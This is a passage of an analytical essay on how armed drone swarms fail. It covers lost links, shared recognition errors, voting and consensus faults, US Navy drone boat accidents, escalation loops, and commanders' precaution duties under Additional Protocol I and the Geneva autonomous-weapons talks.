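One broken connection can cut off a whole swarm. In August 2025 a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen US Navy drone boats idle off California for almost an hour. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Starlink had already performed poorly in April, when the Navy was controlling several boats and aerial drones at once. A larger group can therefore make a lost link more likely, because its members share the same capacity.

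What happens next depends on the lost-link behaviour. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixed responses for a search-and-rescue swarm. If a drone's regular contact messages stop or its signal becomes too weak, it returns to base. If the satellites are badly placed for an accurate position, it lands. A separate monitor on each drone would enforce these responses even if the swarm software failed. The design exists only on paper, without hardware or flight tests.

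These choices are sensible for an unarmed drone, but each can go wrong for an armed one. A drone that lands may leave a live warhead in a village. A drone that flies home needs to know its own position, which the jamming that cut its link may also have corrupted. The landing rule might not help, because it checks how well the satellites are placed, not whether their signals are genuine.

The designer could instead let the drones continue the attack. If the link in the 30-drone mission fails in the sixth minute, nobody can stop them for the remaining 14 minutes. Breaking off would be safer for anyone the software has misidentified, but it would let an enemy end the attack by jamming the link. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to choose the more dangerous setting, and the makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone went further by leaving out the link.

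### Thirty drones and ten lorries

Having many drones can protect against errors only if the drones make different mistakes. In that case, one faulty drone among 30 can do only limited damage, and comparing it with the others might reveal its error.

Suppose ten civilian lorries drive through the box while the 30 drones are searching it. Every drone examines every lorry, making 300 examinations, each with a 1% chance of mistaking the lorry for an armoured vehicle. The expected number of mistakes is 300 × 0.01 = 3 whether or not the drones' errors are related, but related errors are distributed differently from unrelated ones.

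If errors in the 300 readings are independent, the chance of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, but usually only one drone misreads a given lorry and the other 29 read it correctly. If the drones err identically, there are only ten independent chances of error, one for each lorry. The chance of at least one misreading falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, but when it happens all 30 drones pick the same wrong target.

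Real drones fall in between, because they run the same software but see a lorry from different angles. *Perception-Limited UAV Positioning* (Shayegan, 2026) derives formulas for a similar problem, in which a drone carrying a mobile phone mast may misjudge whether buildings block its view of each user. The formulas use a correlation, ρ, that is 0 for independent errors and approaches 1 as the errors become identical. The middle row below applies the formulas to the lorries with ρ = 0.3.

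| Drones' errors | Expected misreadings | Chance of at least one | Average number when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 95% | about 3 |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.3) | 3 | 49% | about 6 |
| Identical | 3 | 9.6% | about 31 |

The last figure is slightly above 30 because the drones occasionally misread more than one lorry. Variance measures how widely the number of errors varies from case to case. Shayegan's formula for it is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ], where N is the number of drones looking at one lorry and p is the chance of error. With 30 drones and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 9.7 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

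Errors on different lorries may also be correlated. If all ten are the same model and the software has a flaw that affects that model, the misreadings could all occur together. The expected number would still be 3, but the swarm would have a 1% chance of making all 300 misreadings and a 99% chance of making none.

Shared errors are also harder to find in testing. If every drone makes the same errors, ten test missions with ten lorries each have a 37% chance of showing no misreading, and the testers might conclude that the software is safe. If the errors were independent, the testers would almost certainly see mistakes on the first or second mission.

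Agreement among drones is weak evidence when they run the same software. If each drone has a 1% chance of misidentifying a lorry, the chance that three drones all misidentify it is one in a million when their errors are independent, but one in a hundred when their errors are identical. An operator who sees 30 drones report an armoured vehicle may have no more evidence than one drone would provide, and a vote among the drones would not correct an error they all share.

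Backup systems within a single drone have the same weakness. Giacomossi and colleagues rely on two navigation channels, each failing about once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both channels would fail together about once in 100 million hours, well within the target of no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. But if just 1% of a channel's failures came from a cause that also disabled the other, both would fail together about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the target allows.

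### Varied sensors and varied software

One remedy is to give each drone more than one kind of sensor. A painted plywood tank may fool an ordinary camera but not an infrared one, because it lacks an engine's heat. If two sensors each independently mistake 1% of lorries for targets, and the drone attacks only when both detect a target, the error rate falls to 0.01%. The drone will also miss more real targets, because either sensor can rule one out, and a commander under pressure may want to relax the requirement that both agree.

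The extra sensor adds weight and cost, and combining the images is difficult. *DGE-YOLO* (2025) uses 28,439 pairs of ordinary and infrared drone images, some of which remain slightly misaligned, so the two sensors may not show the same object in exactly the same place. Its training labels also come from the infrared images alone, so a labelling mistake there would affect what the software learns from both. At night the ordinary camera may contribute little, which leaves the drone relying mostly on the infrared one.

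The other remedy is to vary the software. Suppose three companies each write the recognition program for ten of the 30 drones, and each program independently misreads 1% of lorries. The chance that at least one program misreads at least one of the ten lorries is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, compared with 9.6% for identical software. A typical error now affects ten drones instead of 30, but the expected number of misreadings is still 3, so variety alone does not reduce errors. It prevents wrong attacks only if the swarm does not attack when the programs disagree. All three programs would then have to misread the same lorry, and the chance of that happening with any of the ten lorries is about one in 100,000.

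That figure assumes that the programs are independent, which is doubtful. Seven of the eight families that Liezenga and colleagues tested were trained on the same public collection of everyday photographs. Programs from different companies could therefore make the same mistake about a vehicle that rarely or never appears in that collection.

Varied software also costs more to write, test and update, and the drones must still work around one another. In another US Navy test in 2025, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, a drone boat stalled and one from a rival manufacturer ran into it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters did not attribute the collision to the mix of manufacturers, and two identical boats might also have collided. But UNIDIR warns that backup systems can cause accidents, because they add interactions nobody foresaw and encourage operators to take more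 risks.

Using different programs and adding a second kind of sensor do not correct errors in the information that people give to the whole swarm. A swarm running three different programs, with two kinds of sensor on each drone, would still attack armoured ambulances if the target description did not exclude them.

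## Errors that arise when drones coordinate

A drone with good sensors and correct software can still attack the wrong target because of a message from another drone. Coordination lets drones correct one another's mistakes, but it can also spread a mistake through the group. Some errors arise only from the exchange between drones, so an engineer who inspected each drone separately would miss them.

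### Group behaviour from local rules

Software for a distributed swarm often gives each drone a few rules for responding to its neighbours, with no plan for the group as a whole. *Swarm Drones* (2025), from the Pakistani policy institute IPRI, names two kinds. In Boids, which Craig Reynolds devised in 1987 to animate flocks of birds, each member avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them. Consensus algorithms bring the members' separate estimates, such as of a target's position, into agreement. Engineers call the resulting group pattern emergent behaviour, because no line of code describes it.

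Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, describe a group of ten small wheeled robots and an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light fell on it, but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shade did, and that difference was enough to move the whole group towards the beacon. Neither a single robot nor a group of fewer than five could find the way.

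Armed forces want drone swarms because they can adapt quickly to changing conditions. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* describes the corresponding style of command as governing at the "edge of chaos". But the behaviour that emerges when drones interact can be harmful even when every drone follows its rules. For example, smoke may hide a red V2U drone from the orange one that is ready to replace it. Both may then dive at the same vehicle, and the orange one may arrive while medics are pulling out the crew.

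### One false reading, round by round

Suppose five drones, A to E, are estimating how far east of a road junction an enemy column stands. They fly in a ring, and each exchanges messages only with the drones on either side of it. In each round, every drone moves its estimate towards its neighbours' estimates:

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + ε Σⱼ [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

Here xᵢ(t) is drone i's estimate after round t, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and ε sets how far the estimate moves in one round. With ε = ¼, each new estimate is half the drone's old estimate plus a quarter of each neighbour's.

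The column is at the junction, so the correct estimate is 0 metres. Four drones have this estimate, but drone A starts with a false reading of 800 metres.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 | 250 | 187.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 187.5 |

After ten rounds, all five estimates are within 5 metres of 160, the average of the original readings. Sharing estimates has removed about four-fifths of drone A's error, but the four drones that were right are now off by about 160 metres.

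The outcome is much worse if A's sensor sticks at 800 metres and A keeps sending that figure without adjusting it. B and E reach 362.5 metres after three rounds. After 30 rounds, or three seconds at ten rounds a second, all the drones are within 50 metres of 800. An operator who checks whether the drones agree will see almost perfect agreement, even though the figure comes from the one broken sensor and the other four work.

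A designer can prevent this by having each drone take the median (the middle value) of its own estimate and its neighbours' estimates. B then has the values 0, 0 and 800 (from A's broken sensor), and stays at 0. But the median also discards a correct reading if only one drone has it. If only A is at the right angle to see the red cross on a vehicle, the rule will discard A's warning.

### Three composition rules

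Drones that share an estimate still need a composition rule to determine whether to attack. Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, compares three such rules in *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026).

Under a unanimity rule, a small group attacks only if every member's reading passes that member's own threshold. One faulty drone cannot start an attack, but something as minor as a muddy lens can let it block one. A commander who keeps losing real targets this way may be tempted to lower the thresholds. Oktenli considers unanimity the easiest rule to trace afterwards, because the commander can point to a chain of recorded human confirmations. He thinks Ukraine's small drone teams worked roughly like this early in the war. If software gives all the confirmations instead, an investigator will find no human decision in the chain.

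Under the quorum rule Oktenli describes, a large operation can lose many drones and still succeed if enough of the others reach their targets. A swarm can apply the same rule earlier, by voting on what a target is. The group then tolerates a few faulty drones, but if the majority is wrong, the drones that were right follow it anyway. Responsibility becomes harder to trace, because no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful, and investigators have to reconstruct what the group did.

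Under a leader rule, one drone decides and the rest follow. Oktenli's example is Russian long-range strike packages, as analysts have often described them. The decision is easy to locate in principle, but an enemy who deceives the leader misdirects every follower. Oktenli would then ask whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do. If the swarm replaces a lost leader automatically, investigators also need to know which drone was leading at the time. A broken radio link can leave the swarm with two leaders, when each half stops receiving signals from the other and so selects a new leader.

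Long before a swarm flies, designers and commanders choose the rule it follows. Oktenli points out that if the design never required a human decision, a commander cannot find one afterwards.

### A three-of-five vote

Voting works very well against independent errors. Suppose five drones vote on whether a civilian lorry is an armoured vehicle, each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, and three votes are enough for an attack. There are ten ways to choose the three drones that err, so the chance that exactly three do is

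10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² = 0.0000098

The chances of four or five errors add almost nothing. The vote is wrong about once in 100,000 votes, a thousand times less often than a single drone is.

If there is also a 0.2% chance of a shared error that makes all five votes wrong, the chance of a wrong verdict rises to about 0.2%, or one verdict in 500. That is roughly 200 times the earlier figure, even though each drone is almost as accurate as before.

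The table compares the three composition rules under both assumptions. It also shows how often each rule would miss a real armoured vehicle if each drone independently overlooked one in ten.

| Rule for five drones | Wrong attack, independent errors | Wrong attack, with the shared error added | Real target missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must confirm | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 500 | 41% |
| Three of five suffice | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.9% |
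| Leader decides | 1 in 100 | 1 in 83 | 10% |

Once the shared error is included, requiring all five drones to agree is only as safe as requiring three of five. Without that error, unanimity would be 100,000 times safer. A commander who insisted on unanimity would therefore accept many missed targets for very little added safety.

Drones can also make a vote less reliable by influencing one another. Suppose they vote in turn, and the last three copy the first two whenever those agree. If the first two are wrong, all five votes will be wrong. The chance of a wrong verdict rises to about one in 9,400, roughly eleven times the original figure, even though the drones share no flaw and no sensor is faulty. Drones that average their estimates before voting have a similar problem, because their votes are no longer independent.

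### False messages

A broken or captured drone may send "attack" to one neighbour and "hold" to another, which is worse than sending both the same wrong vote. Computer scientists call such a member Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), a paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. In the classical result, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them may send false messages.

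Three drones cannot reliably agree if one of them is Byzantine, meaning that it may send false or conflicting messages. For example, if C receives "hold" from A, but B reports that A sent it "attack", then either A sent different orders or B is misreporting A's order, and C cannot tell which. A fourth drone gives C another report, so C can follow the majority. In general, tolerating f Byzantine drones requires a swarm of at least 3f + 1, so five drones can tolerate one and 30 can tolerate nine.

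Those numbers depend on assumptions that a battlefield may break:

- Every drone can send messages directly to every other.
- The receiver knows which drone sent a message and can detect that an expected message has not come.
- No message changes on the way, but a faulty drone can misreport what others sent, because messages carry no unforgeable signature.

Secure signatures relax the limit because they prevent B from forging an order from A. Missing connections make the limit stricter, since Danny Dolev later showed that tolerating f drones that send false messages also requires the network to stay connected after losing any 2f members. The ring of five drones cannot tolerate even one such drone, because losing two members can split the rest into separate groups. Jamming also removes connections, so a swarm that could tolerate nine such drones at take-off may tolerate fewer over the target.

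*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in defending robot swarms. The robots used digital tokens, and harmful robots lost their influence over the group because they soon ran out of them.

A protocol that meets the 3f + 1 limit ensures that the honest drones reach the same decision, but that decision can still be wrong. For example, they can all mistake a lorry for a tank. Oktenli warns that an enemy could slowly distort a swarm's shared picture over weeks while the swarm's internal records stayed consistent with one another.

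### Robots that half fail

Engineers often assume that swarms are robust because no member is essential. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) examined that assumption for a group of wheeled robots that stayed together by radio and surrounded a beacon. They listed six faults: failure of the motors, the radio, the obstacle sensors, the beacon sensor, the control system, or all systems at once. They worked out how each fault would affect five group behaviours if it occurred in a small share of the robots.

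Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the group, nine had minor effects and six had serious ones. All six serious cases involved a robot that could no longer move properly but was still part of the radio network. The other robots stayed with it, which held the group in place. A robot that failed completely did the least harm, because the rest treated it as an obstacle and went around it.

The severity ratings were based on whether the swarm could still do its job, so they need revising for armed drones. Seven of the nine effects rated minor were robots that lost the group and wandered off. Losing one robot hardly affects the swarm's job, but a stray robot carrying a warhead could seriously endanger people nearby.

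Bjerknes and Winfield later measured the anchoring effect with their ten robots. They disabled one or two robots at a time, with ten runs for each case, and timed how long the rest took to get clear. The first row of the table is their estimate for a failed robot that did not slow the group.

| What failed | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| No slowing (for comparison) | 328 seconds |
| One robot, completely | 387 seconds |
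| Two robots, completely | 453 seconds |
| One robot, motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 seconds |

The last figure makes the swarm's performance look better than it was. In four of those ten runs the swarm broke down and never reached the beacon, and in the other six as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones. The times varied a lot between runs, so the small difference between no slowing and one dead robot may be chance. The effect of a robot with dead motors is too large to dismiss as chance. Its infrared signals still marked it as a member of the group, so the others were drawn towards it.

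Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated how reliable larger swarms would be. In their model, the time needed to get clear grows in proportion to the number of robots, and more robots also means more failures. They assumed that each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing and that the swarm copes as long as 90% of its robots are working. Under those assumptions, their formula gives a reliability of about 0.9 for 20 robots, 0.73 for 30 and 0.5 for 40. Tripling the average time between failures allows a swarm of 70 to reach 0.9, so making each robot more reliable helps much more than adding robots.

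These numbers don't transfer directly to aircraft. The 90% threshold comes from trials with ten slow ground robots, and a quadcopter whose motors stop will fall out of the swarm instead of holding it in place. But a drone can partly fail in other ways, such as losing speed while its neighbours still match its pace, or sending the same position after its receiver freezes. The drone with the stuck sensor in the averaging example has also partly failed, and it would do less damage if its radio failed too.

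The obvious remedy is for the swarm to detect and isolate a half-failed member, which both papers compare to an immune system. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tests a way to deal with gradual faults before they hinder the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as reacting to a failure. An armed swarm could send home a drone with a weakening motor, for example. But the swarm needs a rule for deciding which member is faulty, and a bad rule might expel the only drone that had correctly recognised an ambulance.

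### The US Navy's drone boats

In the June 2025 towing accident, a US Navy drone boat's autonomy software came on too early, and the boat followed a rule much like those that keep drones in a swarm from colliding. It had to stay 80 metres from all other objects, and it sped away from the towboat while still tied to it, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as quoted by Isegoria. If the towline was shorter than 80 metres, as seems likely in a harbour, the boat could never get far enough away, because it pulled the towboat along with it.

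The drone boat sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until the towboat overturned. The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone. The drone then turned back and advanced quickly, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain put his vessel between it and the man in the water. The episode lasted three minutes.

The Navy told DefenseScoop that the boat had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it. According to Manson, an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that released the safety lock on the autonomy mode. The boats later gained a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

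A few weeks later, one drone boat ran over another that had stalled. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Dawn, quotes no official explanation. It cites a person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Pentagon's innovation unit afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The reported causes do not explain why the moving boat failed to steer around the stalled one.

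After the May 2025 exercise in which Anduril's software idled a group of drone boats, four sailors warned in a routine report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately, according to the Wall Street Journal excerpt in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Anduril replied that such exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place to discover problems, Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. This is a fair defence of testing, but the same mismatches could arise in combat if a force assembles a swarm from several suppliers' products.

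Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that three Corsairs, made by one of the two companies whose boats had collided, struck a naval maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran in July 2026. The strike was the first American use of sea drones in combat. The other company's boat took part in a live-fire exercise off Hawaii that month. Operators can run that model individually or as a swarm, but nothing in the article suggests that boats coordinated with one another in either operation.

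### Normal accidents

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that accidents like these are to be expected. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory, set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for people to work out what is happening.

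Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but the control panel light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it, so the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The valve, the light and the operators' response had each seemed manageable alone.

The towing accident followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. A mistaken message, a distance rule and a tow line are each harmless alone, and three minutes was too short for anyone to work out how they were interacting. A swarm is more complex, because each drone responds to the others as well as to the enemy, and more tightly coupled, because it may attack within seconds. Scharre concludes that testing can make accidents rarer but cannot rule them out, so a force should ask how much damage a weapon could do before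 people regained control.

A weakness of the theory is that it gives no failure rate. A commander who knows that a swarm will eventually fail in an unforeseen way still can't tell whether to expect this once a month or once a century. Almost any accident can also look "normal" afterwards to someone searching for unexpected interactions.

Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Aircraft land within about a minute of each other on a short, crowded deck, and the crews are young and constantly changing. The researchers attributed the carriers' good record to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of treating small errors as warnings. Even the most junior sailor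 on deck must halt flight operations if they see a danger.

Some of the response to the towing accident fits this model. The Navy halted the activity for a safety review, and rival companies began sharing safety lessons. But carriers are safe because people can see a problem and stop the work. The people overseeing a swarm may be far away or have no link to it. Scharre also observes that carrier crews perfect their routines in peacetime, whereas a weapon at war faces an enemy trying to make it fail. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better, even in an organisation that took safety very seriously.

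Good organisations can probably make accidents rare during launch, towing and training, because they repeat these activities and can learn from them. They have less experience to draw on when a swarm first meets an enemy, and the least when that enemy also has a swarm.

### Chain reactions between opposing swarms

Two automated systems can form a feedback loop that neither owner designed. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a textbook about flies above $23 million on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen found that one program repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, slightly undercutting it, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each full round raised both prices by about 27%, and they kept rising while nobody checked them.

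Opposing swarms could do the same with attacks. Suppose ten of one army's drones stray across the front after a navigation error. The other army's swarm replies with two drones for every one it detects, so it sends 20. The first army's swarm replies with 0.6 drones for every one it detects, so it sends 12, more than the ten that strayed. Each full exchange multiplies the number of drones the first army sends by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so after ten exchanges it is sending about 62. If its reply rate were 0.4, the multiplier would be 0.8, and it would be sending about one drone after ten exchanges.

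The fighting grows or dies out depending on the product of the two rates, and each army knows only its own rate. The first army could test its software thoroughly and find nothing alarming, because its swarm always sends fewer drones than it meets. Real exchanges would be messier and would end when one side ran out of drones, if not sooner, but they could kill people before either headquarters learned that the first ten drones had been lost.

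Scharre calls this danger a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones share index down by about 9% before it recovered most of the loss within the hour. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market helped stop the fall. Scharre says exchanges can impose such pauses because every trader is subject to them, but nobody has that power over both sides in a battle. The market example shows that such loops can form, but not how likely they are between swarms. There is no publicly known case of one between swarms. An army can still limit its own part in a loop without knowing anything about the enemy's software. For example, it could require a person's approval before its swarm sends more than ten drones in reply, which would keep the loop from growing past ten without that approval.

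## What a commander decides by activating a swarm

Requiring a person to approve a swarm's attack is a useful safeguard only if that person knows roughly what the swarm will do. Someone who attacks with a piloted drone can usually see the target first, but the commander of the 30-drone mission approves attacks on armoured vehicles that may not have reached the box yet. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person operating such a weapon may not know which target it will hit, when, or where.

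The commander does know the target profile, which is the term *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, uses for the set of conditions under which a sensor-based weapon applies force. In the 30-drone mission, the profile fits any armoured vehicle inside the box during the 20 minutes, including ones the commander never thought about. An operator with a working link might still stop an attack, but if the link has failed or a drone dives within seconds of finding a vehicle, activation was the last human decision before the explosion.

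### The duties in Article 57

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places its main duties of care on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the 30-drone mission, that phrase covers the commander and probably the planners who drew the box and wrote the target description. Under Article 57's duties of precaution and proportionality, they must do "everything feasible" to verify targets, and may weigh only a "concrete and direct military advantage" against the civilian harm they expect.

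The duty to call off an attack arises only once it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful, and a commander who receives no pictures can learn little after launch. Anyone who launches drones without a link, like those that struck Zaporizhzhia, therefore has to make sure beforehand that the attack will be lawful.

The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol. But the duty to verify targets is also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, as Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

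These duties do not require certainty. At talks in Geneva in September 2026, Singapore's delegate argued that the legal standard is based on a weapon's expected effects and does not require perfect prediction. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the argument in an automatic transcript.

### Verifying a target before it appears

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and establishing which particular object the attack will hit. The commander of the 30-drone mission can do much of the first three before launch, using scout images, test results and legal advice. The fourth has to wait until a drone finds a vehicle. Sari gives the example of rocket launchers, which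 are military objectives as a class. Knowing this does not establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or a lorry.

He finds support in war crimes cases about ordinary weapons. Dragomir Milošević commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The judges in his appeal did not accept that the character of a zone made attacks on it lawful, and looked instead at who the victims were in specific incidents. By the same reasoning, a commander whose swarm burned an ambulance could not defend the attack simply by showing that the box lay in a combat zone.

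Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty to verify at activation when the weapon selects the target. He reads the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as holding, on the contrary, that the operator must finish verifying before launch. The ICRC position paper he cites, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), notes that forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. Verifying in advance is realistic there because almost anything that fits the target profile will be a military target, but it is much less realistic on a road that ambulances use. The ICRC also lists swarm technology among the trends that could erode existing limits.

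Sari's view also has the awkward consequence that software must do any verification that happens in the air without a person taking part. Proportionality becomes harder to judge as well, because he argues that nobody can finish weighing civilian harm against military advantage before verifying the target.

A commander can partly get around this by planning for the worst target that the limits allow. For example, if the warhead endangers people within 50 metres, the commander can forbid attacks within 50 metres of any building. This keeps expected harm to people indoors low wherever a vehicle turns up. The rule doesn't protect a family walking beside the vehicle, so a person or a system still has to check for bystanders before the drone dives.

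### One attack or thirty

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but gives no method for counting them. If one person launches thirty drones for one purpose, that could be one attack or thirty, and the count used can change the result of a proportionality assessment.

Suppose the commander expects the swarm to destroy ten armoured vehicles. Nine are in open fields, where each strike carries an expected 0.1 civilian deaths. The tenth has broken down beside a crowded bus stop, and hitting it would probably kill three civilians. The expected total is 9 × 0.1 + 3 = 3.9 deaths, which might look proportionate to destroying ten vehicles. The tenth strike is much harder to justify on its own, because it would probably kill three civilians to destroy a vehicle that cannot move. Leaving it out reduces the expected deaths to 0.9 and has little effect on the mission.

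Assessing strikes one by one can also hide harm. Suppose instead that each of 30 strikes carries an expected 0.2 civilian deaths and that destroying one vehicle seems worth that risk. If the enemy retreats after losing ten vehicles, the other 20 strikes add four expected deaths for little further advantage. A commander who judged only a typical strike before launch would miss this, because the value of each strike depends on what the earlier ones achieved.

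States have tended to favour the wider view of military advantage. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that military advantage means the advantage of the attack as a whole, and several other NATO members made similar declarations. But the Protocol also forbids bombarding clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were a single target. The duty to minimise civilian harm still applies at the bus stop, and on Sari's reading, the duty to verify each vehicle does too.

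The safest reading is that both tests apply. The mission as a whole must be proportionate, and so must any strike whose risks the commander can foresee separately. This takes more work than a single calculation, but the swarm's software can help if it lets the commander exclude places such as the bus stop.

### What the commander needs to know

| Subject | What to find out before launch | When not to activate |
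|---|---|---|
| Targets | Which vehicles fit the profile, including protected ones | Ambulances share a hull with troop carriers and the software cannot tell them apart |
| Civilians | Who lives, works and travels in the box at that hour | Nobody has checked recently, although a scout drone was available |
| Duration | How soon the latest picture of the area will be out of date | The mission would outlast it and nobody could recall the drones |
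| Area | How far the drones could stray if their navigation failed | A village lies within that distance |
| Error rates | How often the software misreads vehicles in this terrain and weather, and whether the drones share errors | The only tests took place in very different conditions |
| Means of stopping | Whether a recall would arrive, and what the drones do if it does not | They would continue, and civilians could enter the box |

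This list applies Article 57 to the example and does not appear in any treaty. A commander could sometimes address one of these concerns by tightening another limit. A small, evacuated box makes a poor recall system less dangerous, and human approval of each target can make up for weak recognition software.

The chance of misreading a civilian vehicle rises with the length of the mission. Even in 20 minutes, the traffic in the four-kilometre box could change completely three times, because a vehicle moving at 40 km/h crosses it in six minutes. If 30 civilian lorries an hour use the road, about ten will pass through in that time. Drones that all make the same errors, at a rate of 1%, then have a 9.6% chance of misreading at least one, as in the earlier example. In an hour-long mission, 30 lorries would pass through and the chance would rise to 26% with the same software.

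A limit on the number of attacks would restrict how many times a swarm could repeat a mistake, but it would not make the first mistake any less likely. If a shared flaw makes the software misread all ten lorries, a swarm without a limit could attack all ten. A swarm that had to stop after three attacks could hit no more than three before a person renewed its permission.

Commanders are easiest to condemn for not knowing something they could have found out. If ten minutes of scouting would have revealed the traffic to a clinic and the situation allowed for the delay, launching without scouting breaches the duty to take feasible precautions. When nobody could find something out in time, such as the enemy's plans for decoys, the commander may still be able to launch lawfully, but only if the limits on the mission keep the harm acceptable even when the guess is wrong. An unknown error rate is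 a particular problem because the commander has no basis for weighing it, whereas a commander who knows the rate is 5% can compensate for it.

### The Geneva draft

States have been trying to agree on rules like these under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted elements of a possible instrument. The group's mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding.

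The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains a prohibition that fits the problem of ignorance closely. Nobody may use an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

- People in a responsible chain of command assess the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.
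- Those responsible limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake alone.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The 30-drone mission limits target type, time and area but not the number of attacks. Its commander could meet that part of the draft by adding a limit on attacks. But the draft contains no figures, so the commander could not use it to judge whether 12 square kilometres was too large an area or 20 minutes too long.

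Under the draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and remains with states, parties to a conflict and individuals. The group had already agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines. States would have to investigate incidents that may have broken international humanitarian law, and should provide training and interfaces that operators can understand.

In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reports that observers told the chair in January 2026 that parts of the draft were too weak. They objected that it only recommended testing and training, and that it dropped earlier language on predictability and reliability. Some also worried that the word "significantly" would let a weapon make smaller changes to its mission by itself.

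### The report of 4 September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus. The official date is 4 September, but the chair had proposed stopping the conference clock, and the session ran into the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that certain states, including Russia and the United States, significantly watered down the result. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed several subjects missing from the report, and Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

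| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch; the chair's phrase was international law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Design and development | The rules apply from the design stage | No reference |
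| Changes by the weapon to its mission | None that are significant without a human | Missing, according to France |
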